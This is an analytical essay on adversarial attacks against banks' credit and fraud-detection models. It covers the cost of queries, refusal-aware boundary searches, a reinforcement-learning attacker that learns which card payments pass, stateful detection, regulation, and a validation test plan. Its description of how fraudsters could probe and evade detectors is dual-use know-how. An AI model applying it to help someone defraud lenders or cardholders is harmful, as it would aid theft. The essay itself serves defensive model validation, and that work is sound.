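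The comparison that would settle most of this is still missing. It needs a defended financial model, an attacker whose data come from another lender or an earlier period, and a substitute with the same defence as the target. Researchers could start with Lending Club alone, training the substitute on older loans and the target on newer ones. For a harder test, they could train the substitute on Prosper loans, using only the fields both platforms share. Running direct, transfer and query attacks on the same target, with the same changeable fields and budget, would then show how much of the protection in the 2023 results came from adversarial training and how much came from giving the attacker the wrong substitute.

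## What can an attacker learn from a live system's decisions?

An attacker who has no data to train a substitute model can still learn from the bank's answers. In the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, an attack that used only the model's scores did almost as much damage as one that used its gradients, but the attacker could query the model thousands of times for free. The fraudster in the opening example sees only approvals and refusals, and has to pay for each one.

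### What a query costs

A researcher can query a model a million times overnight in a laboratory, but a fraudster has to make a real payment or application for each query. A payment needs a stolen card, which the bank may block after a refusal. An application needs an identity with a plausible credit history, and in the US it usually leaves an enquiry on the credit file that other lenders can see. The fraudster learns only whether the payment or application was approved, and the answer may take days to arrive.

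A refusal therefore costs the attacker much more than an acceptance. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, propose measuring an attack by

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_refused · c_refused

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_refused is the number that the system refuses, c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c_refused is the extra cost of a refusal. Their main example is a social network that filters out indecent images. A Facebook user can upload 1,000 harmless photos to an album, but seven violations of the rules lead to a one-day ban on posting. They estimate that a refused query on such a platform costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an accepted one.

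Most attacks ignore this difference. Debenedetti and colleagues ran five decision-only attacks on an image network, and the network refused between 50% and 84% of the queries, partly because of how these attacks search. Suppose a thief wants to know the largest payment that a detector lets through, somewhere between 0 and 1,024. With ten payments, the thief can find the answer to the nearest 1 by repeatedly halving the range, but the detector refuses about five of the payments. The thief could instead start at 1 and raise the amount by 1 each time. This might take 1,000 payments but would end at the first refusal. Debenedetti and colleagues built this slower search into existing attacks.

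Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, found a compromise between the two searches. If a refusal is weighted c times as heavily as an acceptance, their search tries a point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the accepted end instead of the midpoint. With c = 9, the thief's first payment would be about 102 instead of 512. Combined with a similar change to how attacks estimate gradients, this search improved on earlier methods by up to 40% in some image tests.

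To see how much the cost measure matters, suppose a stolen card costs a thief $20, every refusal blocks a card, and each try costs another $1 in time and fees. These prices are invented. The query counts below come from Debenedetti and colleagues' tests on an image network, so a fraud model's would differ. RayS is a decision-only attack that moves every input up or down by the same amount and searches for the combination of directions that reaches the boundary soonest.

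| Attack | Accepted queries | Refused queries | Laboratory cost, at 0.1 cents a query | Cost to the thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,802 | 1,789 | $3.59 | $39,371 |
| RayS | 84 | 244 | $0.33 | $5,208 |
| RayS, changed to avoid refusals | 287 | 103 | $0.39 | $2,450 |

In laboratory tests, the modified version of RayS looks slightly worse than the original, but it costs the thief less than half as much. The thief still spends $2,450 to disguise one payment. If each disguised payment brings in $500 after other costs, the attack is profitable only if the same disguise works at least five times, on cards whose different histories may change the detector's decision.

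Avoiding refusals isn't always worthwhile. The same approach reduced HopSkipJump's refusals by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8, while increasing its accepted queries by a factor of 350 to 1,400. It worked better for RayS, including on a commercial detector of indecent images, where it cut the median number of refusals from 172 to 79. On a platform that restricts an account after seven violations, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25.

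### High success rates without a query count

Some published attacks on financial data appear to make these costs irrelevant, because they reportedly succeed on nearly every record after a few steps. In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) attacked eight models on a public dataset of credit card applications. The success rate was 95.8% for XGBoost and at least 95.7% for every other model.

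Their attack first ranks the fields by SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs by how much each contributed. It then makes random changes, mostly to the influential fields, and enlarges them until the decision flips. Next, it uses binary search to move back to the decision boundary. Finally, it moves the fields one at a time towards their original values for as long as the decision stays flipped.

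Kazoom and colleagues count iterations, with a maximum of 10, when they describe the number of queries as small, but one iteration can involve several queries. By their analysis, the last stage alone can need a query for every change to every field. With 15 fields and up to 10 changes to each, that would be as many as 150 queries. Calculating SHAP values also requires running a model many times, normally with access to its scores. An outsider who sees only decisions would have to calculate them on a substitute model, and the resulting ranking might be wrong for the target.

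The attack keeps each field within its permitted range and each category valid, and Kazoom and colleagues say it also enforces business rules. They don't report what share of the altered applications a lender's checks would accept. Other researchers would struggle to find out, because the credit dataset's publishers replaced the field names with meaningless symbols.

*Black-Box Adversarial Entry in Finance through Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Agarwal and Ratha, 2021) describes an earlier attack that applies mathematical operations to individual fields. It works the same way whatever the classifier, which suggests that it needs little feedback from the target. The abstract does not report how many queries the attack used or what share of records were feasible, but it mentions that financial fields can depend strongly on each other.

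Kazoom and colleagues report success rates for this attack from 32% on a decision tree to 86% on a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. The second figure, 86.12%, is oddly close to the model's accuracy before the attack, 86.13%. Either the attack flipped almost every record that the model had classified correctly, or the paper mistakenly lists the model's accuracy after the attack as the success rate, in which case the attack had almost no effect on this model.

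### A learner that pays for its mistakes

A card thief has no original payment that the fraudulent one must resemble, and profits as soon as a payment is accepted. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi and colleagues point out that fraudsters can't separate their queries from their attacks, because each query is an attempted fraud. HopSkipJump would suit a card thief poorly, because it uses hundreds of queries to make an accepted payment more like a refused one.

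Lunghi and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. The program can set some features of a payment, such as the amount. It can see but not change others, such as the type of card, and the rest are hidden. For each payment, it chooses values for the features it controls and is then told only whether the detector blocked the payment. A payment that passes earns a reward of 1, and a blocked one earns 0. The program needs no training data and no access to the detector's weights or gradients. Lunghi and colleagues measure the average success rate from the first attempt, so early failures count.

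They tested it on simulated card payments. The detector was either a neural network or a random forest, combined with a rule that rejected payments with extreme values. In the most realistic setting, the attacker could neither see nor change the features summarising the history of the card and the shop's payment terminal. The table compares the learning attacker with ordinary frauds and with an attacker who imitates genuine payments without learning from the detector's decisions.

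| Detector | Ordinary frauds that pass | Imitation | Learner, first 300 frauds | Learner, first 1,000 | Learner, first 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 19% | 33% | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| Random forest | 18% | 26% | 24% | 25% | 28% |

Judging from the averages, the neural network blocked about 60 of the first 300 payments but only about 10 of the next 700, because the learner had found a pattern that nearly always got payments through. Against the random forest, the learner learned almost nothing and did barely better than imitation over 4,000 frauds. A bank that compared the two detectors on ordinary fraud would have found them equally good.

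Random forests don't always hold up this well. When the learner controlled every feature of the simulated payments, its average success against the forest over 4,000 frauds rose from 28% to 75%. The forest had probably held up better before because it relied on history that the attacker couldn't change. On the 2013 European card data, the learner's average success against a forest was between 64% and 91%, depending on how many features it controlled. Those features are mixtures that no thief can set directly, and Lunghi and colleagues chose at random which ones the learner could change. The simulated payments limit the attacker more realistically, but their fraud patterns are invented.

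The training data were also unrealistic because half of the payments were frauds, but this probably doesn't exaggerate the danger. At the reported precision and recall, both detectors flag about 4% of genuine payments, which would mean over 4,000 false alarms in 100,000 payments. A bank that couldn't review that many would have to raise its alarm threshold, which would let more fraud through even if no one tried to evade the detector.

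Other simplifications favour the attacker. The detector answers at once and never retrains, and nothing limits how fast the payments arrive. Lunghi and colleagues say that limits on payment frequency and the presence of categorical fields, among other obstacles, keep their attack from being an immediate threat to real systems. The attack also uses 300 cards, which a lone thief is unlikely to have. A group that buys stolen cards in bulk might have that many, and could pool what it learns from all of them.

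Lunghi and colleagues didn't run a gradient attack on the same detectors, so we can't tell whether a white-box test would have ranked the forest above the network. A test with a small perturbation budget might have missed the network's weakness.

### Noticing repeated attempts

A bank can also examine queries together. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* keeping a history of queries and searching it for sequences that seem intended to build an adversarial example. The HopSkipJump attack, for instance, involves sending hundreds of near-copies of one record.

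Honest users sometimes send similar inputs too, such as successive frames from a security camera. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore adds a second check. After finding a group of similar queries, the system tests whether the model's scores are related over time, as they tend to be when an attacker chooses each query in response to the last answer. On images, it detected up to 100% of attacks with a false alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier system. Attackers can weaken this kind of detection by making their queries less alike or spreading them over many accounts.

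Fraud detectors already have some memory of this sort. Lunghi and colleagues (2023) describe aggregated features that include a card's recent activity, so a burst of trial payments can raise the fraud score without any extra system. But each feature covers one card or one shop, so a thief who uses every card once, in a different shop each time, barely changes any of them.

Similar queries are also less suspicious in finance than in image classification. Thousands of people may pay about 40 at a supermarket on the same evening. An honest borrower who is refused 12,000, approved for 8,000 and then asks for 10,000 is behaving like an attacker who tests the midpoint between a refusal and an approval to locate the decision boundary. If 50,000 honest customers sent a lender several similar applications in a year, a false alarm rate of 6% would wrongly flag 3,000 of them.

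The learner in *FRAUD-RLA* would be hard to catch at first because it tries widely different payments. Once it settles on a pattern that works, its payments become more alike, and complaints from cardholders would show the bank what they have in common. The bank could then block the pattern, but the thief would keep the money taken before the complaints arrived.

### Do criminals probe banks' models?

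Recent official reports describe much automated crime, but little that resembles these experiments. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) reports that AI agents can now plan and carry out whole fraud schemes, from researching victims and stealing their login details to writing ransom notes. The agents it describes deceive people and break into systems rather than test which payments a bank's model lets through. The assessment also reports that AI-enabled fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as other fraud, a figure from a report on cryptocurrency scams by Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency.

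In one case in INTERPOL's assessment, a capable criminal group in South America targeted a bank's identity checks. The group moved victims' phone numbers to its own devices to intercept security codes, changed the delivery addresses on the victims' accounts, and ordered new credit cards. It also used laser equipment to forge fingerprints. INTERPOL does not mention any attempt by the group to learn how a fraud model scored its purchases.

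The FBI's warnings concern break-ins to computer networks. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks, Hospitals* (2026), criminals have used an AI tool called ARTEX against financial firms, among others, and one campaign stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* describes a second FBI notice about similar intrusions. Someone who gets into a bank's network may be able to copy customer histories, or the fraud model itself, and would then not need to learn from the model's refusals.

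The closest description of automated probing is in BioCatch's *The war arrived on schedule*, which repeats the company's warning that AI agents would let fraudsters adapt invented identities in real time while opening accounts. That would be a query attack in the sense used here, but BioCatch sells fraud detection to banks, and its warning is not a measurement.

None of these sources gives a count of attempts to probe a bank's fraud or credit model, and public figures are hard to find. Banks can look for such attempts more easily because they hold the logs. It would be hard to find an innocent explanation for a long series of attempts from apparently unrelated customers, each with an amount about halfway between the last one accepted and the last one refused.

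### When a limit on attempts is enough

A white-box test can show that a model has weak spots without showing how easily someone could find them by trial and error. Suppose two lenders' models both fail completely, meaning that some permitted change would win approval for every refused application. Both lenders allow five attempts per person, but one in five of the permitted changes works at the first lender and one in 10,000 at the second.

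An applicant who makes random permitted changes has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting past the first lender's model and about a 0.05% chance of getting past the second's. The limit therefore gives the second lender a good deal of protection but the first almost none, although the white-box success rate is 100% for both. Either lender could estimate its own figure by making random feasible changes to applications it has refused. The random search by Melo and colleagues had 500 attempts per payment, so a limit far below 500 would have stopped some of the frauds that got through, but not those that succeeded within the first few tries.

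The second lender's protection disappears if attackers can get answers somewhere else. Many lenders let people check their chances online before applying, without leaving a mark on their credit file. If the checker runs the same model as the real application, it offers nearly free queries, and limiting applications does little good. A per-account limit also does little good if the attacker can open hundreds of accounts and what works for one invented applicant also works for another.

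A limit on attempts also fails against an attacker who has prepared a record in advance. A transfer attack needs only one query, and on undefended Lending Club networks it could cause most of the damage that a direct attack does. With five attempts, the attacker could submit the best record from each of five substitute models. The second lender's 0.05% applies only to random guessing, so the lender should also count how many of its refusals a few well-prepared applications can overturn.

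A thief attacking a card-payment system profits if the payments that pass bring in more than the blocked cards cost. Suppose a blocked card costs $20 and a payment that passes brings in $200. At the learner's 80% success rate against the neural network, 300 attempts would bring in $48,000 and cost $1,200 in blocked cards. At its 24% success rate against the random forest, they would bring in $14,400 and cost $4,560. The thief would profit in both cases, so the cost of blocked cards would not be a deterrent. To protect the neural network, the bank would have to stop the thief within the first few dozen payments, before the learner finds its pattern, which requires recognising that payments on different cards come from the same person.

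## Which attackers should financial model validation assume?

A bank has to decide which attackers its validation team should imitate. The main US and EU texts on the subject leave that choice to the bank.

### What the rules ask for

SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011, was the central US text on model validation until those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), contains nothing about deliberate manipulation or what an attacker might know. It divides validation into a review of the model's design, a comparison of its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring while the model is in use. Comparing outputs with outcomes could reveal some successful attacks on a fraud detector but far fewer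 on a credit model, because a lender can't easily tell whether a borrower defaulted through dishonesty or bad luck.

The guidance isn't binding. The agencies will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of model risk. The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software from its definition of a model. A rule that blocks any payment above three times the cardholder's average would therefore fall outside the definition, although a thief has to get past both the rule and the model.

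More specific guidance may follow. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, says the agencies plan to request information about banks' use of AI. It also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* quotes an OCC report that lists cybersecurity threats and still-evolving validation methods among the challenges of advanced AI.

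Supervisors elsewhere have also mostly chosen guidance. The Bank of England's SS1/23 has set out expectations for model risk management, including independent validation, since May 2024. Canada's federal supervisor, OSFI, will apply its *Guideline E-23* to all models at all the institutions it regulates from 1 May 2027. Singapore's monetary authority issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026 that cover every financial institution and every form of AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the oversight requirements start in October 2027 and the controls on each system's life cycle start in October 2028.

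*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act turns some ethical principles into binding requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Providers must take measures "where appropriate" against several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples and model evasion.

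Article 15 doesn't specify what the attacker knows, how many attempts they get or how much they can change. A lender could therefore argue that either a white-box test or a decision-only test is appropriate to its risks. It is also unclear whether "unauthorised third parties" covers an applicant who lies on a form the lender invited them to fill in.

According to the Bank of Finland's summary, the high-risk list includes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, except AI used to detect financial fraud. Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* adds that the exception applies when fraud detection is the system's main purpose. The Article 15 duty will therefore apply to credit scoring but not to card-fraud detection, where attackers are more common and can try more often.

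It doesn't apply to credit scoring yet either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) applies the requirements to credit scoring and the other uses on the same list from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Lenders will want to know whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

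### White-box results as governance evidence

Since the rules don't specify an attacker, a researcher can offer almost any attack as evidence for validation. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) presents a test procedure for banks' model-risk teams. It applies FGSM and ten-step PGD attacks to one neural network trained on credit-default data, changing each scaled field by up to 0.05. PGD lowers the network's ROC AUC from 0.735 to 0.658 and its accuracy from 81.3% to 74.3%.

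The confidence intervals before and after the attack don't overlap, which Baviskar reasonably calls "governance-grade evidence" that the damage is real and not sampling noise. But the intervals come from resampling the borrowers, so they only show how much the result might vary with different borrowers under the same attack. A better attack could push the ROC AUC well below the post-attack interval.

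A validator could conclude that small changes to the inputs can seriously harm this network's predictions, but not that 0.658 is the worst case or that an outsider could cause the same damage. Baviskar's examples of attackers include customers who game a scorecard and people who probe a scoring service, but the attacker in the test has the network's weights, which neither group would have. The limits on changes also apply mostly to one field at a time, so some of the altered records may be internally inconsistent.

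As Baviskar reports, adversarial training improved the network both with and without an attack. The ROC AUC rose from 0.735 to 0.743 without an attack and from 0.658 to 0.666 under PGD. But PGD lowered the AUC by about 0.077 whether or not the network had adversarial training, so by this measure the training made the model slightly better but no more resistant. Adversarial training did reduce the average gap between predicted and actual default rates under attack, from about 8 percentage points to 3.

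In a companion paper, *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, Baviskar (2025) tested whether attacks do more damage in bad economic times. Using Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015, Baviskar trained one boosted-tree model on loans made when the VIX, an index of expected volatility in US share prices, was below 15, and another on loans made when it was above 20. PGD lowered the ROC AUC by 0.045 for the calm-period model and by 0.088 for the stress-period model, a ratio of 1.97. Baviskar concluded that stress nearly doubles the danger from attacks.

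The other measures don't show the same pattern. In the calm period, accuracy fell slightly more (by 40 percentage points, compared with 38) and expected loss, the paper's measure of financial damage, rose more (by 213%, compared with 198%). The two periods also had different models, so the difference in ROC AUC might come from the models rather than the economy.

Both models had a ROC AUC of 1.0000 before the attack, which is implausibly high for predicting defaults. They probably used some of the fields that Lending Club filled in after making each loan, such as the total repaid, which no lender has when it decides on an application.

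The attack was also weak. Baviskar estimated a gradient for the tree models by moving each field by 0.0001 and checking whether the output changed. The output changes only if the field's value lies within 0.0001 of one of the tree's thresholds, so the attack leaves every other field unchanged, even if a change of 0.01 would have flipped the decision. Baviskar describes the ratio of 1.97 as a lower bound because other attacks might do more damage. But a stronger attack might do more damage in calm periods too, so the true ratio could be higher or lower.

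Expected loss is an even worse guide to fraud here. The formula multiplies the model's own predicted probability of default by the amount at stake. A defaulter who successfully disguises an application lowers that probability, and so lowers the reported loss. It rose because the attack mainly made good borrowers look bad, which no applicant would want. At a cut-off of 50%, the attack led the models to flag 44% to 50% of good borrowers, but it got only about 5 more of the 348 defaulters past the calm-period model and 15 more of the 364 past the stress-period model. (Baviskar calls this cut-off the 50th percentile of predicted risk, but the error counts fit a predicted probability of 50%.)

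Testing under different economic conditions is still worthwhile. A validator could run the same attack on loans from several periods, using a single model that relies only on information from the application. If the attack succeeded more often in bad years, the lender could tighten its checks when the economy worsens. Neither paper includes a black-box attack, so neither can show how much of the damage an outsider could do.

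### A test plan

A more useful validation would test the model on the same records against three kinds of attacker: one with full knowledge of the model, one with only outside data, and one who sees only the model's decisions. Attacks with full knowledge show how many weaknesses the model has, and the other two show how many of those an outsider can exploit. The plan below is for a credit model, but most of it also works for fraud detection.

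1. **Fix the changeable fields and the validity rules.** Fraud investigators and the staff who handle applications should do this before anyone runs an attack. For each field, they write down who supplies it, what evidence the lender checks and how large a lie would go unnoticed. Past applications in which the lender later verified the income show how far people really misstate it, which is a better guide than a budget of 0.1 standard deviations. For card fraud, the list should contain actions, such as switching cards or waiting a day. The attack itself should enforce the rules, since the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues found that filtering afterwards misses nearly all the valid attacks.

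2. **Attack with full knowledge, using both gradients and search.** For a tree ensemble, an exact solver or attacks built on neural networks can take the place of the gradient attack. The testers should count only changes that help the attacker, such as those that get a bad loan approved. They should report that count alongside the model's ranking quality.

3. **Check that no weaker attacker does better.** The testers compare the attacks record by record. If a less informed attacker flips a record that the fully informed one missed, they add it to the white-box total and find out why the stronger attack failed. They repeat this check after each of the next two steps.

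4. **Attack from a substitute model trained on outside or old data.** The data could come from a public source, or from loans the lender made several years ago, as a stand-in for a leak. The people who build the substitute shouldn't have access to the real model. If the real model has had adversarial training, at least one substitute should have it too.

5. **Run a decision-only attack on the whole system.** The attacker gets a realistic number of tries, waits as long as a real applicant for each answer, and has to get past the input rules, document checks and human reviewers. The reviewers shouldn't know which applications are tests. The testers record how many tries each success took. They should also submit the best records from the substitute, because a model may approve an application that a reviewer would stop.

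A bank that buys its model from a vendor may not be able to follow this plan. The Federal Reserve notes that vendors may withhold a model's code, data or methods. The bank can still run search attacks with unlimited queries if the product returns scores, and it can run attacks that use substitute models or only the product's decisions. It should ask the vendor for the results of a gradient attack or an exact solver, including the settings used and the fields that were allowed to change. The full white-box test is more important for a vendor's model that many banks share than for most models.

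### A hypothetical example

Suppose a lender tests a new credit model on 1,000 applications that the model correctly declined. The figures in this example are invented. In practice, a lender doesn't know whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so it would have to use past loans that went bad and that the new model would decline.

| Attack | Applications flipped |
|---|---|
| Gradient attack, full knowledge | 300 |
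| Search attack, full knowledge | 40 others |
| Substitute trained on old loans, one submission each | 90 |
| Decision-only attack on the whole system, up to 50 tries each | 60 |

Together, the two attacks with full knowledge of the model flipped 340 applications, so the model's robust accuracy on this sample is at most 66%. A lender that stopped after the gradient attack would have reported 70%. The substitute and decision-only attacks flipped no applications outside those 340.

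The 66% is enough to justify rejecting the model or restricting its use, but not approving it, because a better attack might lower the figure further. To approve the model, the lender also needs a lower limit on robust accuracy. Suppose a certificate proves that, for 500 of the remaining 660 applications, no permitted change could flip the model's decision. The true robust accuracy is then between 50% and 66%, and the lender can decide whether 50% would be acceptable.

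The lender can also use the 340 altered applications for monitoring. Suppose 220 of them combine a higher stated income with a different loan purpose. The lender can watch for a rise in that combination and ask for payslips when it appears. It can also rerun all 340 after each retraining, which takes minutes. If the new model declines them all, that shows only that these applications no longer work, so the lender should still repeat the full-knowledge attacks.

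The lender can use the 60 attacks to choose a limit on tries. Suppose 12 of them succeeded within five tries and 48 took longer. A limit of five tries per person, if the lender can enforce it, would stop those 48 but none of the 90 attacks from the substitute. Document checks are a better defence against those 90.

An outsider might have both old loan data and 50 tries. If both attacks worked on 20 of the same applications, this attacker could flip 130 in total, or 13%, so neither 9% nor 6% would be a safe estimate of what outsiders can do.

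To estimate the money at risk, the lender needs to know how many people will attempt the attack. Suppose it expects 200 attempts a year and loses 5,000 on each one that succeeds.

| Attacker | Success rate | Bad loans a year | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only decisions, 50 tries | 6% | 12 | 60,000 |
| Has old loan data | 9% | 18 | 90,000 |
| Has the model's weights | 34% | 68 | 340,000 |

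If all 200 attackers now see only decisions, a leak of the weights would cost the lender up to 280,000 more a year until it replaced the model. That is a rough estimate of what keeping the weights secret is worth. The 340,000 figure could be too low, because a better attack might flip more applications, or too high, because the full-knowledge attacks ran against the model alone and the lender's other checks might stop some of them.

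The 200 is the least reliable number, because how many people will attack a model cannot be measured by attacking it. The figure could rise tenfold if somebody starts selling a recipe that works. The sampling error is small by comparison, since with 1,000 applications the 6% is accurate to within about 1.5 percentage points for this particular attack.

### What to do with the result

The lender should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results. The table assumes that both tests allowed the same changes.

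| White-box test | Black-box tests | What it means | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | No attack tried found many weak spots | Approve the model for the changes tested, and repeat the tests after retraining |
| Pass | Fail | The white-box attack was too weak, or the two tests used different versions of the system | Withhold approval, find the cause and rerun the white-box test |
| Fail | Pass | The model has weak spots, but outsiders can't easily find them | Approve with conditions: protect the weights and data, limit tries, monitor the weak fields and set a date for a new test |
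| Fail | Fail | Outsiders can exploit the model now | Don't let the model decide alone. Verify the fields that attackers can change, retrain and test again |

Suppose the lender in the example set a limit of 15% for every test. Its model fails the white-box test at 34% but passes the black-box tests, where even the outsider who combines old data with 50 tries flips only 13%. The lender could approve it with conditions. With a limit of 10%, the model would fail both kinds of test. A lender that sets the limit after seeing the results can therefore set it to get the verdict it wants.

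A model that fails white-box tests but passes black-box tests is the hardest case to judge. A lender that uses it is relying on secrecy, which is reasonable for a model that the lender built itself, retrains often and keeps on a few machines, but much less so for a vendor's model that many banks use for years. A lender that could switch to human review within a day of a leak can also accept more weak spots than one that would need six months to build a new model.

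When a model passes the white-box test but the system fails the black-box test, the cause may also lie outside the model. The decision-only attack runs on the whole system, so a reviewer may have approved an application that the model had declined. The lender should check where each approval came from before attributing the failure to the model.

### Cost

A large bank may have hundreds of models, and few validation teams include anyone who can attack one. Some steps are also expensive. The decision-only test takes up reviewers' time, and an attacker who waits days for each answer might need months. Critics could fairly object that doing all this for every model would cost a bank more than it could save.

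Most financial models don't need to be tested against an attacker. For example, nobody outside the bank gains much by misleading a model that forecasts how much cash an ATM will need at the weekend. The validation report for such a model can simply record that no outsider has both a motive and a way to change the inputs.

Supervisors already expect validation effort to vary with a model's importance. The Federal Reserve ties the rigour of validation to materiality, which combines a model's purpose with its exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects. In its replies to comments on the Canadian guideline, OSFI says it expects institutions to manage each model according to its risk rating.

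Neither measure is quite right for deciding how much attack testing a model needs, so banks should also ask who would gain from a wrong answer and how many tries an attacker would get. A model that calculates a bank's capital is highly material, but a fraudster has little reason to attack it. A model that approves small online loans without human review may be the easiest to cheat, even if it covers a tiny portfolio.

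A moderate-risk model could have a reduced test. The team agrees on which fields can be changed, takes a sample of declined applications, tries a few hundred random feasible changes on each, and then runs a standard search attack overnight. If even random changes often succeed, the bank has learned, without building a substitute model or involving reviewers, that the model is easy to evade.

The full plan makes sense for models that decide alone, handle a lot of money and face attackers who can try repeatedly. Even then, the bank can run the full-knowledge attacks after every retraining and test the whole system only when there are major changes to the model, the rules or the review process.

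If the full plan cost 100,000, the lender in the example would find it hard to justify for an expected loss of 60,000 a year, and the reduced test would probably be the better choice. A lender that expected 4,000 attempts a year would expect to lose 1.2 million a year from the same model, and could recover the plan's cost by preventing a tenth of that loss.
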